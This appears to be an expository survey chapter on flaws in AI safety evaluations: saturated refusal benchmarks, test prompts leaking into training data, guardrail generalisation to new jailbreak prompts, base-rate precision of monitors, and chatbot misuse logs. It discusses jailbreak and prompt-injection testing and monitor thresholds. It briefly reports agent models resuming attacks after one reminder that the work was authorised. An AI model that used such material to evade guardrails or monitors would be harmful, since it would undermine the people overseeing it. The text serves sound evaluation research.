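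A benchmark is saturated when nearly all current systems score at the top, so it no longer distinguishes them. Suppose two models have true attack success rates (ASRs) of 1% and 3%, and a tester gives each 100 independent prompts. The expected difference in measured ASR is two percentage points, with a standard error of about two points, so the test can't reliably show which model is safer.

Several refusal benchmarks are close to this point. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks. Average pass rates on three of its refusal datasets were between 92% and 94%. HarmBench still separated the models, with an average pass rate of 67%, but an answer passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

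Models' remaining failures on HarmBench may have little to do with plain harmful requests. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, recent models resisted most of HarmBench's plain requests and nearly all of AdvBench's. Of the HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, a quarter are requests for copyrighted text, and another quarter place the request in a longer context. A statistical model with separate abilities for plain, contextual and copyright items predicted unseen results much better than one with a single ability. Two AI models with the same HarmBench score may therefore fail on quite different kinds of items.

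Benchmarks can become saturated for reasons other than age. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks of all kinds, including 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. New prompts can also be too easy from the start. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family had safety scores of 98% to 99% on prompts generated for *SSP-Bench* (2026). Average scores on older, fixed refusal tests had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on these new prompts, so the older tests still gave some information about how models compared.

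A saturated test of plain requests is still useful because it shows that asking directly rarely works on the models tested, but it leaves out much of what models now do. An agent with tools can take harmful actions over many steps, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models attacked a test system in 400 agent runs after being told that the work was authorised, and whenever a model refused, it went ahead after one reminder of the authorisation. Ming and colleagues report that single prompts make up the overwhelming majority of Sangfor's customer traffic, so single-prompt tests still matter, but they can't replace tests of agents.

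### Old attacks as relapse tests

An old attack still works if a system has no defence against it, and attackers have no reason to give up a method that works. Developers can also undo a fix by accident when they retrain a model. Old attacks are therefore worth keeping as relapse tests, which check that a system still resists what it resisted before. Sangfor, for example, deploys a retrained guardrail only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

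Passing a relapse test is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks, even if the tester varies the old ones. Zaro trained four intrusion detectors, then altered features of known attacks that an attacker could control, such as packet size and timing. Under the most effective alterations of a realistic size, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the attack flows. Zaro then left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data and tested the detectors on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the best detector and 22.8% for the worst. The omitted families were no newer than the others, so this experiment measured the effect of unfamiliarity rather than age, but new attacks are unfamiliar too. Language models may generalise better than these detectors.

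Relapse tests should include reworded versions of each attack, because an exact copy may fail only because a filter blocks that wording. Testers should list the attacks that have started working again separately from the results on new attacks. If they average the two, each old attack that a developer has fixed lowers the overall attack success rate and makes it harder to see how often new attacks succeed.

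### Plotting results by date of origin

A tester can measure ageing directly by grouping the items by date of origin, plotting the ASR for each date and reporting the slope. If $d_i$ is the date of item *i* in years, and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of items from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and a model's ASRs on them are 2%, 4%, 7% and 11%. The average is 6%, but the ASR rises by an average of three percentage points a year, and on the newest items it is nearly twice the overall average. For a guardrail model, the tester would plot the detection rate and the false alarm rate on harmless prompts by date. Ageing would appear as a downward slope in the detection rate.

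Each prompt should be dated from when its request or jailbreak first appeared, not from when the corpus came out. An AdvBench request copied into StrongREJECT still dates from 2023. If a prompt combines a jailbreak with a request, each part needs its own date. Few corpora could currently supply these dates, since Piet and colleagues found that most jailbreak datasets lack the dates needed to study change. The standard error should also account for clustering, because hundreds of prompts from one template provide little evidence about the period they come from.

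A slope doesn't show which cause of ageing produced it. Collectors tend to keep jailbreaks that worked when they found them, so recent items have worked against recent models, while older items may have worked only against old ones. Newer items may also cover harder topics. Comparing only items that cover the same topics and were chosen by the same rule would remove some of these differences.

Testing several generations of models also helps to distinguish ageing from leakage. *JailMeter* arranges its results in a grid, with 11 jailbreak methods in order of publication and 12 Llama and GPT models in order of release. The grid shows whether newer attacks work better on a given model and whether a given attack has stopped working on newer models. In general, the ASR fell as the models became newer. A steady change across methods or models is consistent with ageing, whereas a sudden jump in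 ASR for items published after a model's training data ends may be a sign of leakage.

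## Test prompts that end up in training data

Leakage occurs when a developer trains or tunes a system on data that includes test items or close variants of them. A low attack success rate (ASR) may then reflect training on the test rather than greater safety.

Leakage can change scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on three copies of six reasoning benchmarks, mixed with ordinary examples, averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. A model trained on a similar number of ordinary examples averaged 42.5%.

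### Why leakage is different for safety tests

Teaching a model to refuse a known harmful request is useful because that request no longer works, whereas memorising the answer to a maths question has no such benefit. But once the model has learned to refuse that request, its refusal is no longer evidence of how it will respond to prompts it hasn't seen.

Suppose that a developer trains on a share *s* of a corpus. If $a_{\text{known}}$ is the ASR on those prompts and $a_{\text{new}}$ is the ASR on the rest, the measured rate is

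$$\mathrm{ASR}=s\,a_{\text{known}}+(1-s)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If the developer trained on half of the prompts, and the model answers none of those and 20% of the others, the measured attack success rate is 10%. That figure is correct for the whole corpus, but it is half the rate on the prompts that are still a useful test. If the developer published a list of the prompts used in training, testers could exclude them.

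### How test prompts reach a model

Test prompts enter training data most directly when developers copy them into safety training sets. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents the training of a family of open models, whose safety prompts came from existing datasets, real conversations and GPT models. Its developers checked for overlap with their test sets, but others miss such overlap. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin compared 35 guardrail models, including their own. They flagged one from NVIDIA because its training data came partly from Aegis-2.0, a collection of labelled prompts and responses, and overlapped with the Aegis-2.0 test set.

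Prompts also reappear in other benchmarks. A developer might exclude AdvBench and then train on StrongREJECT, which took a tenth of its prompts from AdvBench. Some of the original wording remains. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT each share a small number of prompts with AdvBench. Jailbreak templates spread the same way. Oblakov and colleagues found templates from the safety benchmark S-Eval word for word in their own training data.

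A third route is the web text that developers gather for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *GATE AI*, a report on their own attack detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) consider it almost certain that this text includes well-known public sets of prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model), but they give no counts. The effect on a safety score is harder to predict than when test prompts appear in safety training data, because a web page that lists harmful requests doesn't teach a model to refuse them, and a page that shows successful jailbreaks might even teach it to comply.

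Finally, a developer can tune a model to a public test without training on any of its prompts. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true ASR of 10%, and the developer tests each on the same 100 prompts and releases the one with the lowest score. If the versions' errors are independent, that score will be about 5% on average, although the released version is no safer than the others. The bias is smaller if the versions fail on the same prompts.

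Oblakov and colleagues used three of their four internal test sets to help decide which changes to keep during development. Their model ranked third of 35 on a combined score for 19 groups of benchmarks, but fifth without the three groups they had written and used in development. Those groups also emphasise Russian, the model's speciality, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Oblakov and colleagues did not use the fourth set until the model was final. *Tulu 3* similarly separates a development suite from an unseen one, and a hidden set serves the same purpose when outsiders run the test.

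### "Unseen" attack classes in UNSW-NB15

Leakage can happen without anyone copying a test set. Flood reran a published intrusion detection experiment in which the training and test attacks had different names but looked much the same.

The experiment tested adversarial domain adaptation (ADA), a way to train a detector for a new type of attack from very few examples. ADA's inventors trained the detector on ordinary traffic and eight attack classes from UNSW-NB15, plus 100 examples from a dataset containing ordinary traffic and the ninth class. One neural network converts traffic flows into a form that hides which dataset they came from, while another tries to identify the dataset. The first network also learns to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. If it can do both, what it learned from the eight classes should carry over to the ninth.

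But the ninth class wasn't really new. Flood found that the three most common combinations of packets sent and received in the Exploits class also accounted for 40% of the Shellcode and Reconnaissance classes. Many of these flows appeared to be essentially identical. Flood therefore removed flows that occurred in several classes, along with suspicious features based on time-to-live and response times, and repeated the test with Exploits as the new class:

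| Detector | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 60 passes through the training data | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Baseline, 1,000 passes | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| ADA | 88.0% | 83.5% |

ADA's lead over the first baseline fell from 6 points to 1.5, and the baseline with more training overtook it. The cleaning hardly affected either baseline, so ADA evidently benefited from something the cleaning removed. Since Flood removed the overlapping flows and the suspicious features together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment also covers only one class, because too few Reconnaissance and Shellcode flows remained to test.

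Flood considers the inventors' assumption reasonable, because Exploits and Shellcode are different kinds of attack and nothing in the names suggests an overlap. Topic labels in a red-teaming corpus could mislead testers in the same way. Suppose a tester trains a guardrail on every topic except fraud and then tests it on fraud. If the same requests also appear under "cybercrime", the result is little evidence of how the guardrail handles unfamiliar attacks.

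### Overlap counts

Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to count leaked prompts, but some have counted their own. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a small language model on different kinds of text at the end of pretraining. One kind was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They compared the sources of the safety text with three sets of harmful prompts. Oblakov and colleagues compared their guardrail's training data with the benchmarks they tested it on.

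| Training data | Test set | Test items with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' safety text | BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 (19.6%) |
| | XSTest, harmful prompts | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| | AdvBench | 2 of 520 (0.4%) |
| Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail data | Russian prompt injections | 27.1% |
| | Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% |
| | S-Eval attacks | 10.0% |
| | ToxicChat | 3.2% |

Most of the highest counts arose because the training data and the test prompts shared a source. Lu and colleagues built their safety text partly from BeaverTails, a large set of labelled questions and answers, and 185 of the 196 matches were exact. They removed the matching prompts before calculating their main results. Oblakov and colleagues had trained on the repository that supplied the Russian prompt injections. AdvBench is at least as well known as these sets, yet only two of its prompts matched Lu and colleagues'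 safety text. A test set's fame is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model was trained on it, so developers need to check the sources of the training data.

A small amount of training data can affect many test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA checked the later stages of a new model's training against 30 benchmarks. The developers removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, but these matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions and affected 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Reporting only the share of training data removed would therefore make leakage look much smaller than it is.

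### Why deleting the matches is not enough

Oblakov and colleagues recalculated their scores without the overlapping items, and most hardly changed. On Aegis-2.0 prompts, the F1 score was 0.823 before and after they removed 199 exact matches, and 0.809 after they also removed partial matches. On S-Eval, the detection rate fell from 80.6% to 78.4% when they excluded the category that contained the leaked templates.

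This is only mildly reassuring. Deleting the matches shows whether the model did better on them than on the rest of the test, but not how it would have done without training on them. Training on some items can also raise scores on the others.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained Olmo 3, an open model, on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, whether the training items were exact copies or reworded versions. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there. When they mixed in reworded items at a rate of four in 10,000, which they estimated to be the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

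A tester who compared only the two halves of MuSR would have found no difference and missed the entire 20-point gain. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, training on exact copies of half the tasks raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and 9 points on the other. Refusals might behave differently, since a model can refuse many requests for the same general reason, whereas each programming task needs its own solution. But the experiment would be easy to repeat with half of HarmBench.

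### What text matching misses

The simplest check searches the training data for exact copies of test prompts. *HARC* (2026), which describes a safety training method, used this check and reports that one of the training sets shared topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompts. That rules out direct copying, but the check would miss a test prompt with one word changed.

Many developers therefore look for shared sequences of words. *Tulu 3* counts a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens belong to eight-token sequences that also occur in a single training prompt. It treats a training set as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the prompts in any test set. By that standard, Lu and colleagues' safety text would count as contaminated by BeaverTails but not by AdvBench or XSTest.

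Matching word sequences works poorly on short prompts, and much of AdvBench consists of single short sentences. A 12-word request contains five sequences of eight words, and all five include the four words in the middle, so changing any one of those four removes every match. A rule that looks for 13 shared words in a row, as OpenAI's did for GPT-3, can't match a 12-word request.

Looser matching rules remove too much data. Oblakov and colleagues first tried matching sequences of four characters, which would have removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training data. A strict rule for near matches also removed many harmless prompts that they had deliberately paired with harmful ones on the same topic. These harmless prompts help a guardrail distinguish a question about drugs from a request for help making them.

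Word matching can't detect a test prompt that appears in the training data in another language. The English prompt injections in Oblakov and colleagues' evaluation are translations of the same source items as the Russian ones. Their scan found an overlap of 27.1% for the Russian set but only 0.07% for the English set, and they rightly warn that the low figure doesn't make the English items independent of the training data.

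A developer can find paraphrases by comparing embeddings and having a language model check the closest pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data this way and found at least one item with equivalent content for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. When they applied standard filters to the matching pairs, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The NVIDIA developers combined word sequences, embeddings and a judge model, which should catch more.

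This search can also miss matches. Spiesberger and colleagues could search only 1% of the pretraining text, and their judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task covered only part of the other. What counts as equivalent is also less clear for harmful requests. Two requests for help with phishing may have the same aim but differ in the target, the language and the level of detail, so developers would need to publish the rule they used to decide which requests match.

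Ordinary mistakes can make any of these methods fail. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of its filter missed one reading benchmark because of a preprocessing error and handled another incorrectly. Spiesberger and colleagues later found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic benchmark's test set in one of the model's training datasets. The Olmo team has since corrected that dataset. Oblakov and colleagues sensibly guarded against such failures by planting test items in the training data and checking that their scan found them.

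### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can filter out any document that contains the string before training a model. If a model can reproduce the string, some text containing it was in the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests from 2022, popularised the idea.

The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company removes text that matches benchmark questions rather than filtering by canary string. Orr considers matching stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string. The post argues that developers should do both, since a string can mark discussions of a benchmark that quote none of its questions.

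Both arguments are sound, but Orr's matters more for red-teaming corpora. Someone who copies 30 prompts from one corpus into another almost never copies the canary string with them. The string is therefore most useful against accidental copying of whole files, and nearly useless when prompts spread through seed datasets.

Reproducing the canary string is also weak evidence that a model learned the test itself. The model could have learned the string from the blog posts and other benchmarks' files that contain it, without seeing any BIG-bench questions. Failing to reproduce the string is even weaker evidence that a model didn't learn the test, because a developer may have removed the string and kept the prompts. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) adds that canary strings can't stop a developer from deliberately training on a test to raise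 a model's score.

### Public and new prompts for ten guardrails

When outsiders can't search the training data, they can compare a model's results on public prompts with its results on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for ten guardrail models. The 1,300 public prompts came from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a set of harmless conversations. The 145 new prompts were written for the study, many presented as business or research requests. A model was correct if it blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

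Young lists separate results for nine of the ten models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. Young says the results are consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, and possibly with leakage, but can't prove leakage.

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allows nearly everything will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it has never seen any of it. Young's overall figures make it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone, assuming that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general:

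| Model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public | Harmful only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop almost disappears. The model detected few harmful prompts of either kind, and its public score was higher mainly because it allowed nearly all the harmless ones. The drops for Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B remain very large, so they need another explanation.

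Leakage is one possibility, but the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, topic and difficulty. JailbreakBench's harmful requests are blunt, whereas in the new prompts the aim is hidden behind a plausible professional reason. Across all the models, the error rate on the 28 business prompts was 96.8%. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), and many people would want a guardrail to allow it. Young reports high agreement between labellers, with a *κ* of 0.89, but the labellers may have shared an idea of what the study was testing.

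Results on the public prompts give some evidence that leakage alone doesn't explain the scores. One of the jailbreak collections dates from 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to train on it, yet the average error rate on its prompts was 57%. On JailbreakBench's categories it was between 9% and 28%. If availability alone determined the scores, error rates should have been low on both collections. The bluntness of JailbreakBench's requests explains the difference at least as well as leakage does.

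Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice against new attacks. It had the second-highest score on the new prompts, but a small gap between scores on older and new prompts is a poor reason to choose it, because a guardrail that guessed at random would have no gap. The score on the new prompts and the false alarm rate are more useful.

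### A before-and-after test for leakage

A better test would use older models to measure how difficult new, unpublished prompts are compared with the public ones. It needs two groups of models, one that finished training before the corpus came out and one that trained afterwards. Both groups answer both sets of prompts. The older models can't have trained on either set, so any difference in their results between the two sets reflects the prompts themselves.

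With *A* as the ASR, the estimate of leakage is

$$D=\big(A_{\text{earlier}}^{\text{public}}-A_{\text{later}}^{\text{public}}\big)-\big(A_{\text{earlier}}^{\text{fresh}}-A_{\text{later}}^{\text{fresh}}\big)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Prompts | Earlier models | Later models | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30% | 6% | 24 points |
| Fresh | 32% | 18% | 14 points |

The later models improved by 14 points on the fresh prompts, which they can't have seen, and by 24 points on the public ones, so *D* is 10 points. Comparing the two sets on the later models alone would give 12 points, which is 2 too many because the fresh prompts were also 2 points harder for the earlier models.

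The estimate needs a lot of prompts because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 300 independent prompts in each set, and treating the four rates as independent, the standard error is 4.6 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. With 100 prompts in each set, as in JailbreakBench, the interval runs from about −6 to 26 points, so a 10-point leakage effect could easily go unnoticed. Testing both groups of models on the same prompts usually reduces the error, and having near-duplicate prompts in a set increases it.

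The method assumes that, without leakage, the ASR would have fallen by the same amount on both sets. This is most plausible if the sets cover the same topics and have similar ASRs on the earlier models. If the public prompts start at 5% and the fresh ones at 30%, the public ASR can't fall by more than five percentage points, so the comparison would hide leakage. The tester should use some of the earlier models to match the prompts and others to calculate *D*. Otherwise, prompts that matched only by chance would distort the result.

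Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that training on some of a benchmark's items may help with fresh items written in the same style, which would make *D* too small. To measure the effect of style separately, a tester could add a second fresh set on the same topics, by writers who haven't seen the corpus. Suppose the ASR on this set falls 8 points, from 31% to 23%. The 24-point fall on the public prompts would then divide into 10 points specific to those prompts, 6 points from their style and 8 points that carry over to differently written requests. Only the last 8 points are much evidence of better resistance to attackers who write in their own way.

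The earlier models must have finished all training before each prompt first appeared, which may be earlier than the corpus's release. This includes any training after pretraining, because developers may add safety data then. Open-weight models are the most practical choice because testers can still run the old versions, while many hosted models of the same age are no longer available. Each group should contain several models, so that one developer's unrelated policy change isn't mistaken for leakage.

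### "Out-of-distribution" test sets

Researchers often test a safety method on an "out-of-distribution" set, meaning prompts that differ in kind from those used to build the method. In practice, the term may mean only that the prompts come from a dataset with a different name.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a way to steer models away from unsafe answers by adjusting the models' internal activity. They calculated the adjustments from about 41,000 prompts from seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. They then tested the method on an out-of-distribution set from four other sources, including AdvBench.

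Several of these sources draw on AdvBench. JailbreakBench took about 18 requests from it and StrongREJECT about 31, so the pool could contain copies or variants of up to 49 of AdvBench's 520 prompts (9%). HarmBench's plain requests are also modelled partly on AdvBench. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates using the same procedure for both sets and kept the named sources separate, but they do not report a count of matches between the two sets.

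So few prompts in a pool of 41,000 could hardly have determined the adjustments. On one of the three models tested, the method reduced unsafe outputs by 41.9% on held-out prompts from the original sources and by 39.8% on the out-of-distribution set. On the other two, the reduction was larger on the out-of-distribution set. Copied prompts can't explain these results, but a common style could, because several of the original and out-of-distribution sources consist of openly harmful requests written by researchers or language models. The method carries over to other public corpora, but how well it would work on prompts written in a different style is still unknown.

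Oblakov and colleagues describe Aegis-2.0 as an out-of-distribution test set from outside their team, but their own audit found that 21.3% of its prompts overlapped with their training data. Aegis-2.0 was on their list of test sets to remove from their training data, but the rule for the stage that supplied most of the data deleted only exact copies of whole messages and flagged near matches without deleting them. They also trained on WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, so they say its held-out portion isn't an independent check.

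Before calling a test set out-of-distribution, researchers should trace where its items came from, search the training pool for matches, and publish the number found. A word-count classifier trained on the pool and run on the test set would also show whether the two share a style.

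## Whether test attacks resemble real ones in kind and frequency

A test set with correct labels and no leaked items can still mislead if its contents differ from what a system encounters in use. McHugh (2000) raised this objection to the DARPA evaluations in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had published almost nothing to show that its simulated Air Force base was realistic enough.

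### Traffic that nobody validated

The laboratory said that its background traffic resembled traffic from real bases. As far as McHugh could tell, this claim referred to the wording of emails and how often people used common UNIX programs. False alarms come from background traffic, so a fair test required a detector to raise as many on the artificial traffic as it would on real traffic. McHugh found no published check of this. Real networks also carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, such as storms of packets from badly written software, and nothing in the public record indicated that the simulation included any.

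The simulated network also carried very little traffic. On four days that McHugh checked, the training traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a base with "hundreds" of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits per second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, which rise roughly in proportion to the volume of traffic of the same kind, so nobody could apply the published figures to another network without adjusting for volume.

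Percentages have a similar problem, because the tester must choose what to divide by. Fifty false alarms are 0.005% of a million packets but 0.5% of 10,000 connections. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms, and McHugh remarked that the agency needed to specify 0.1% of what.

The test attacks fell into four groups. In 114 attacks, an ordinary user gained full control of a machine, and in 34 an outsider gained a user's access. Another 99 were denial-of-service attacks, and 64 were probes, in which an attacker only looks for weaknesses. Probes were by far the most common attack that real networks reported, but they made up about a fifth of the test. McHugh called the mix "surely unrealistic" and thought a detection rate averaged over it was highly unlikely to match performance in the field. Lincoln Laboratory also played down the average, but DARPA wanted a single number.

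McHugh worked from public documents, and a missing validation study doesn't prove that the data were bad. On whether the artificial set-up mattered, McHugh answered "Perhaps and perhaps not" and put the burden of proof on the evaluators. Three years later, Mahoney and Chan supplied much of the missing evidence when they found that detectors did far worse on traffic that included real connections. But the evaluation's finding that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks hardly depended on the background traffic. McHugh accepted that finding and complained only that the laboratory could have obtained it with much less work.

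### From testbeds to live networks

A decade later, network operators were still reluctant to use the machine-learning detectors that researchers kept publishing. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá's summary, they argued that errors do far more damage in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning, that traffic varies enormously, that operators can't easily tell what an alarm means, and that good test data are scarce.

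Results from a closed test don't carry over mainly because traffic varies between networks. When training and test data come from one network, the detector learns what is normal there. Another network has different users, equipment and software, so harmless activity that was missing from the training data may set off an alarm. Even an attack run with identical settings can leave different traces on a different network. Chatbot traffic varies in much the same way. A coding assistant and a companion app may use the same model but receive very different requests, so a guardrail threshold that suits one may be badly wrong for the other.

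Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, found the same habit in more recent research. A typical paper proposes a detector, tests it on a public dataset and reports nearly perfect results, as if the dataset were a substitute for production traffic. They call the expectation that such results will transfer "just a hope". The ordinary traffic in CIC-IDS2017 imitates 25 users and a few protocols. Earlier work had shown that the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and four other public collections mostly fail against well-configured web servers. A detector that catches all of these attacks may therefore catch little that would disrupt a real service.

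The paper by Catillo and colleagues is mostly a critical essay, and its evidence on transfer comes from other people's experiments. They recommend that dataset makers vary the settings of each attack, measure how the victim performs while under attack, and document the set-up well enough for others to rebuild it. They also recommend that researchers test on other datasets or, better, on real traffic.

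### Precision at realistic base rates

Even realistic attacks can give a false impression if the test contains too many of them. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained the problem with Bayes' theorem. Let *π* be the base rate (the share of items that are attacks), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The precision, or the share of alarms that are real attacks, is

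$$P=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a guardrail model detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. Here is what happens with 100,000 prompts:

| | Half are attacks | One in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50,000 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 8.7% |

The guardrail is equally good in both columns. In the second, more than nine in ten alarms are false only because harmless prompts are much more common.

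Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers log a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of two in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one record in 100,000 would have a precision of about 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would still be 58%. But if it wrongly flagged one record in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson therefore considered false alarms the limiting factor. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

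The opposite mix, with far more attacks than ordinary records, hides false alarms. Catillo and colleagues imagine a test with 10,000 attacks and 100 ordinary records, in which a detector catches 9,900 attacks and wrongly flags 50 ordinary records. The detector's precision and detection rate are both at least 99%, but it would be intolerable in use because it flags half of all ordinary activity.

Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend keeping real proportions in test data, whereas Catillo and colleagues advise a reasonable balance of attacks and ordinary traffic. The two can be reconciled, because the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f* don't depend on the mix. A tester can measure both on a balanced set and then calculate the precision for any base rate. But *f* must be very small for a detector to be useful, and confirming that takes many harmless prompts. To show with 95% confidence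 that *f* is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent harmless prompts with no false alarms, and JailbreakBench has only 100 harmless requests.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest false alarm rate that still achieves a chosen precision:

$$f\le\frac{\pi d\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)P}$$

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by language models, assumes a base rate of 8%. It requires a precision of at least 70% and allows a monitor to miss up to 25% of cases. None of the models it tested met both conditions. A monitor that caught exactly 75% of cases could meet the precision requirement with a false alarm rate of up to 2.8%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the limit would be about 0.03%, so the test is nearly 90 times more lenient at 8%. The 8% figure is a shaky choice because it estimates how often users send malicious queries, which the benchmark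 uses as the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave.

The base-rate argument is weaker when checks come in stages. Some of Axelsson's critics said that a detector can discard most traffic with little computation before it does any difficult analysis, and McHugh partly accepted this. In the example above, a second guardrail that examines only the flagged prompts would face a base rate of 8.7%. If it were as good as the first and made independent errors, precision would rise to about 90%, but the two together would miss about 10% of attacks. Real guardrails would gain less, because both will often flag the same harmless questions that look dangerous.

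A model's own mistaken refusals burden users rather than giving an analyst a queue of alarms to review. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and a model refuses 1% of harmless requests, it refuses about ten harmless requests for every attack it receives.

All of these calculations need a false alarm rate measured on representative harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guardrail wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain words that people associate with harm. Few ordinary prompts are so misleading, so applying the 4% rate to all harmless prompts would understate precision. It would give a precision of 2.3% when one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the guardrail catches 95% of attacks. If 2% of ordinary prompts were like XSTest's, and the guardrail flagged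 only 0.1% of the others, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.18% and precision about 35%. XSTest does not provide the 2% and 0.1% figures that this calculation needs.

### What public chat logs show about misuse

The best public evidence on how people misuse chatbots comes from logs of real conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They ran two automatic classifiers on the user messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% and Detoxify flagged 8.12%. At least one tool flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers read messages that only one tool had flagged, most did contain toxic content, so each tool missed many toxic messages.

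*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models and compare them. OpenAI's tool flagged 54,427 of these conversations, or 5.4%. That rate isn't directly comparable with WildChat's, because a single flagged message from either the user or the model was enough to flag the whole conversation.

Sexual content is the most common flagged category in both logs. It accounts for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat. In LMSYS, it appears in 62% of flagged conversations, harassment in 39% and violence in 17%, and some conversations fall into several categories.

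Neither log is a fair sample of chatbot use. Both services were free and required no account, and Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations. Links on Reddit brought in users from particular communities. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people test the models and introduce adversarial and explicit prompts early.

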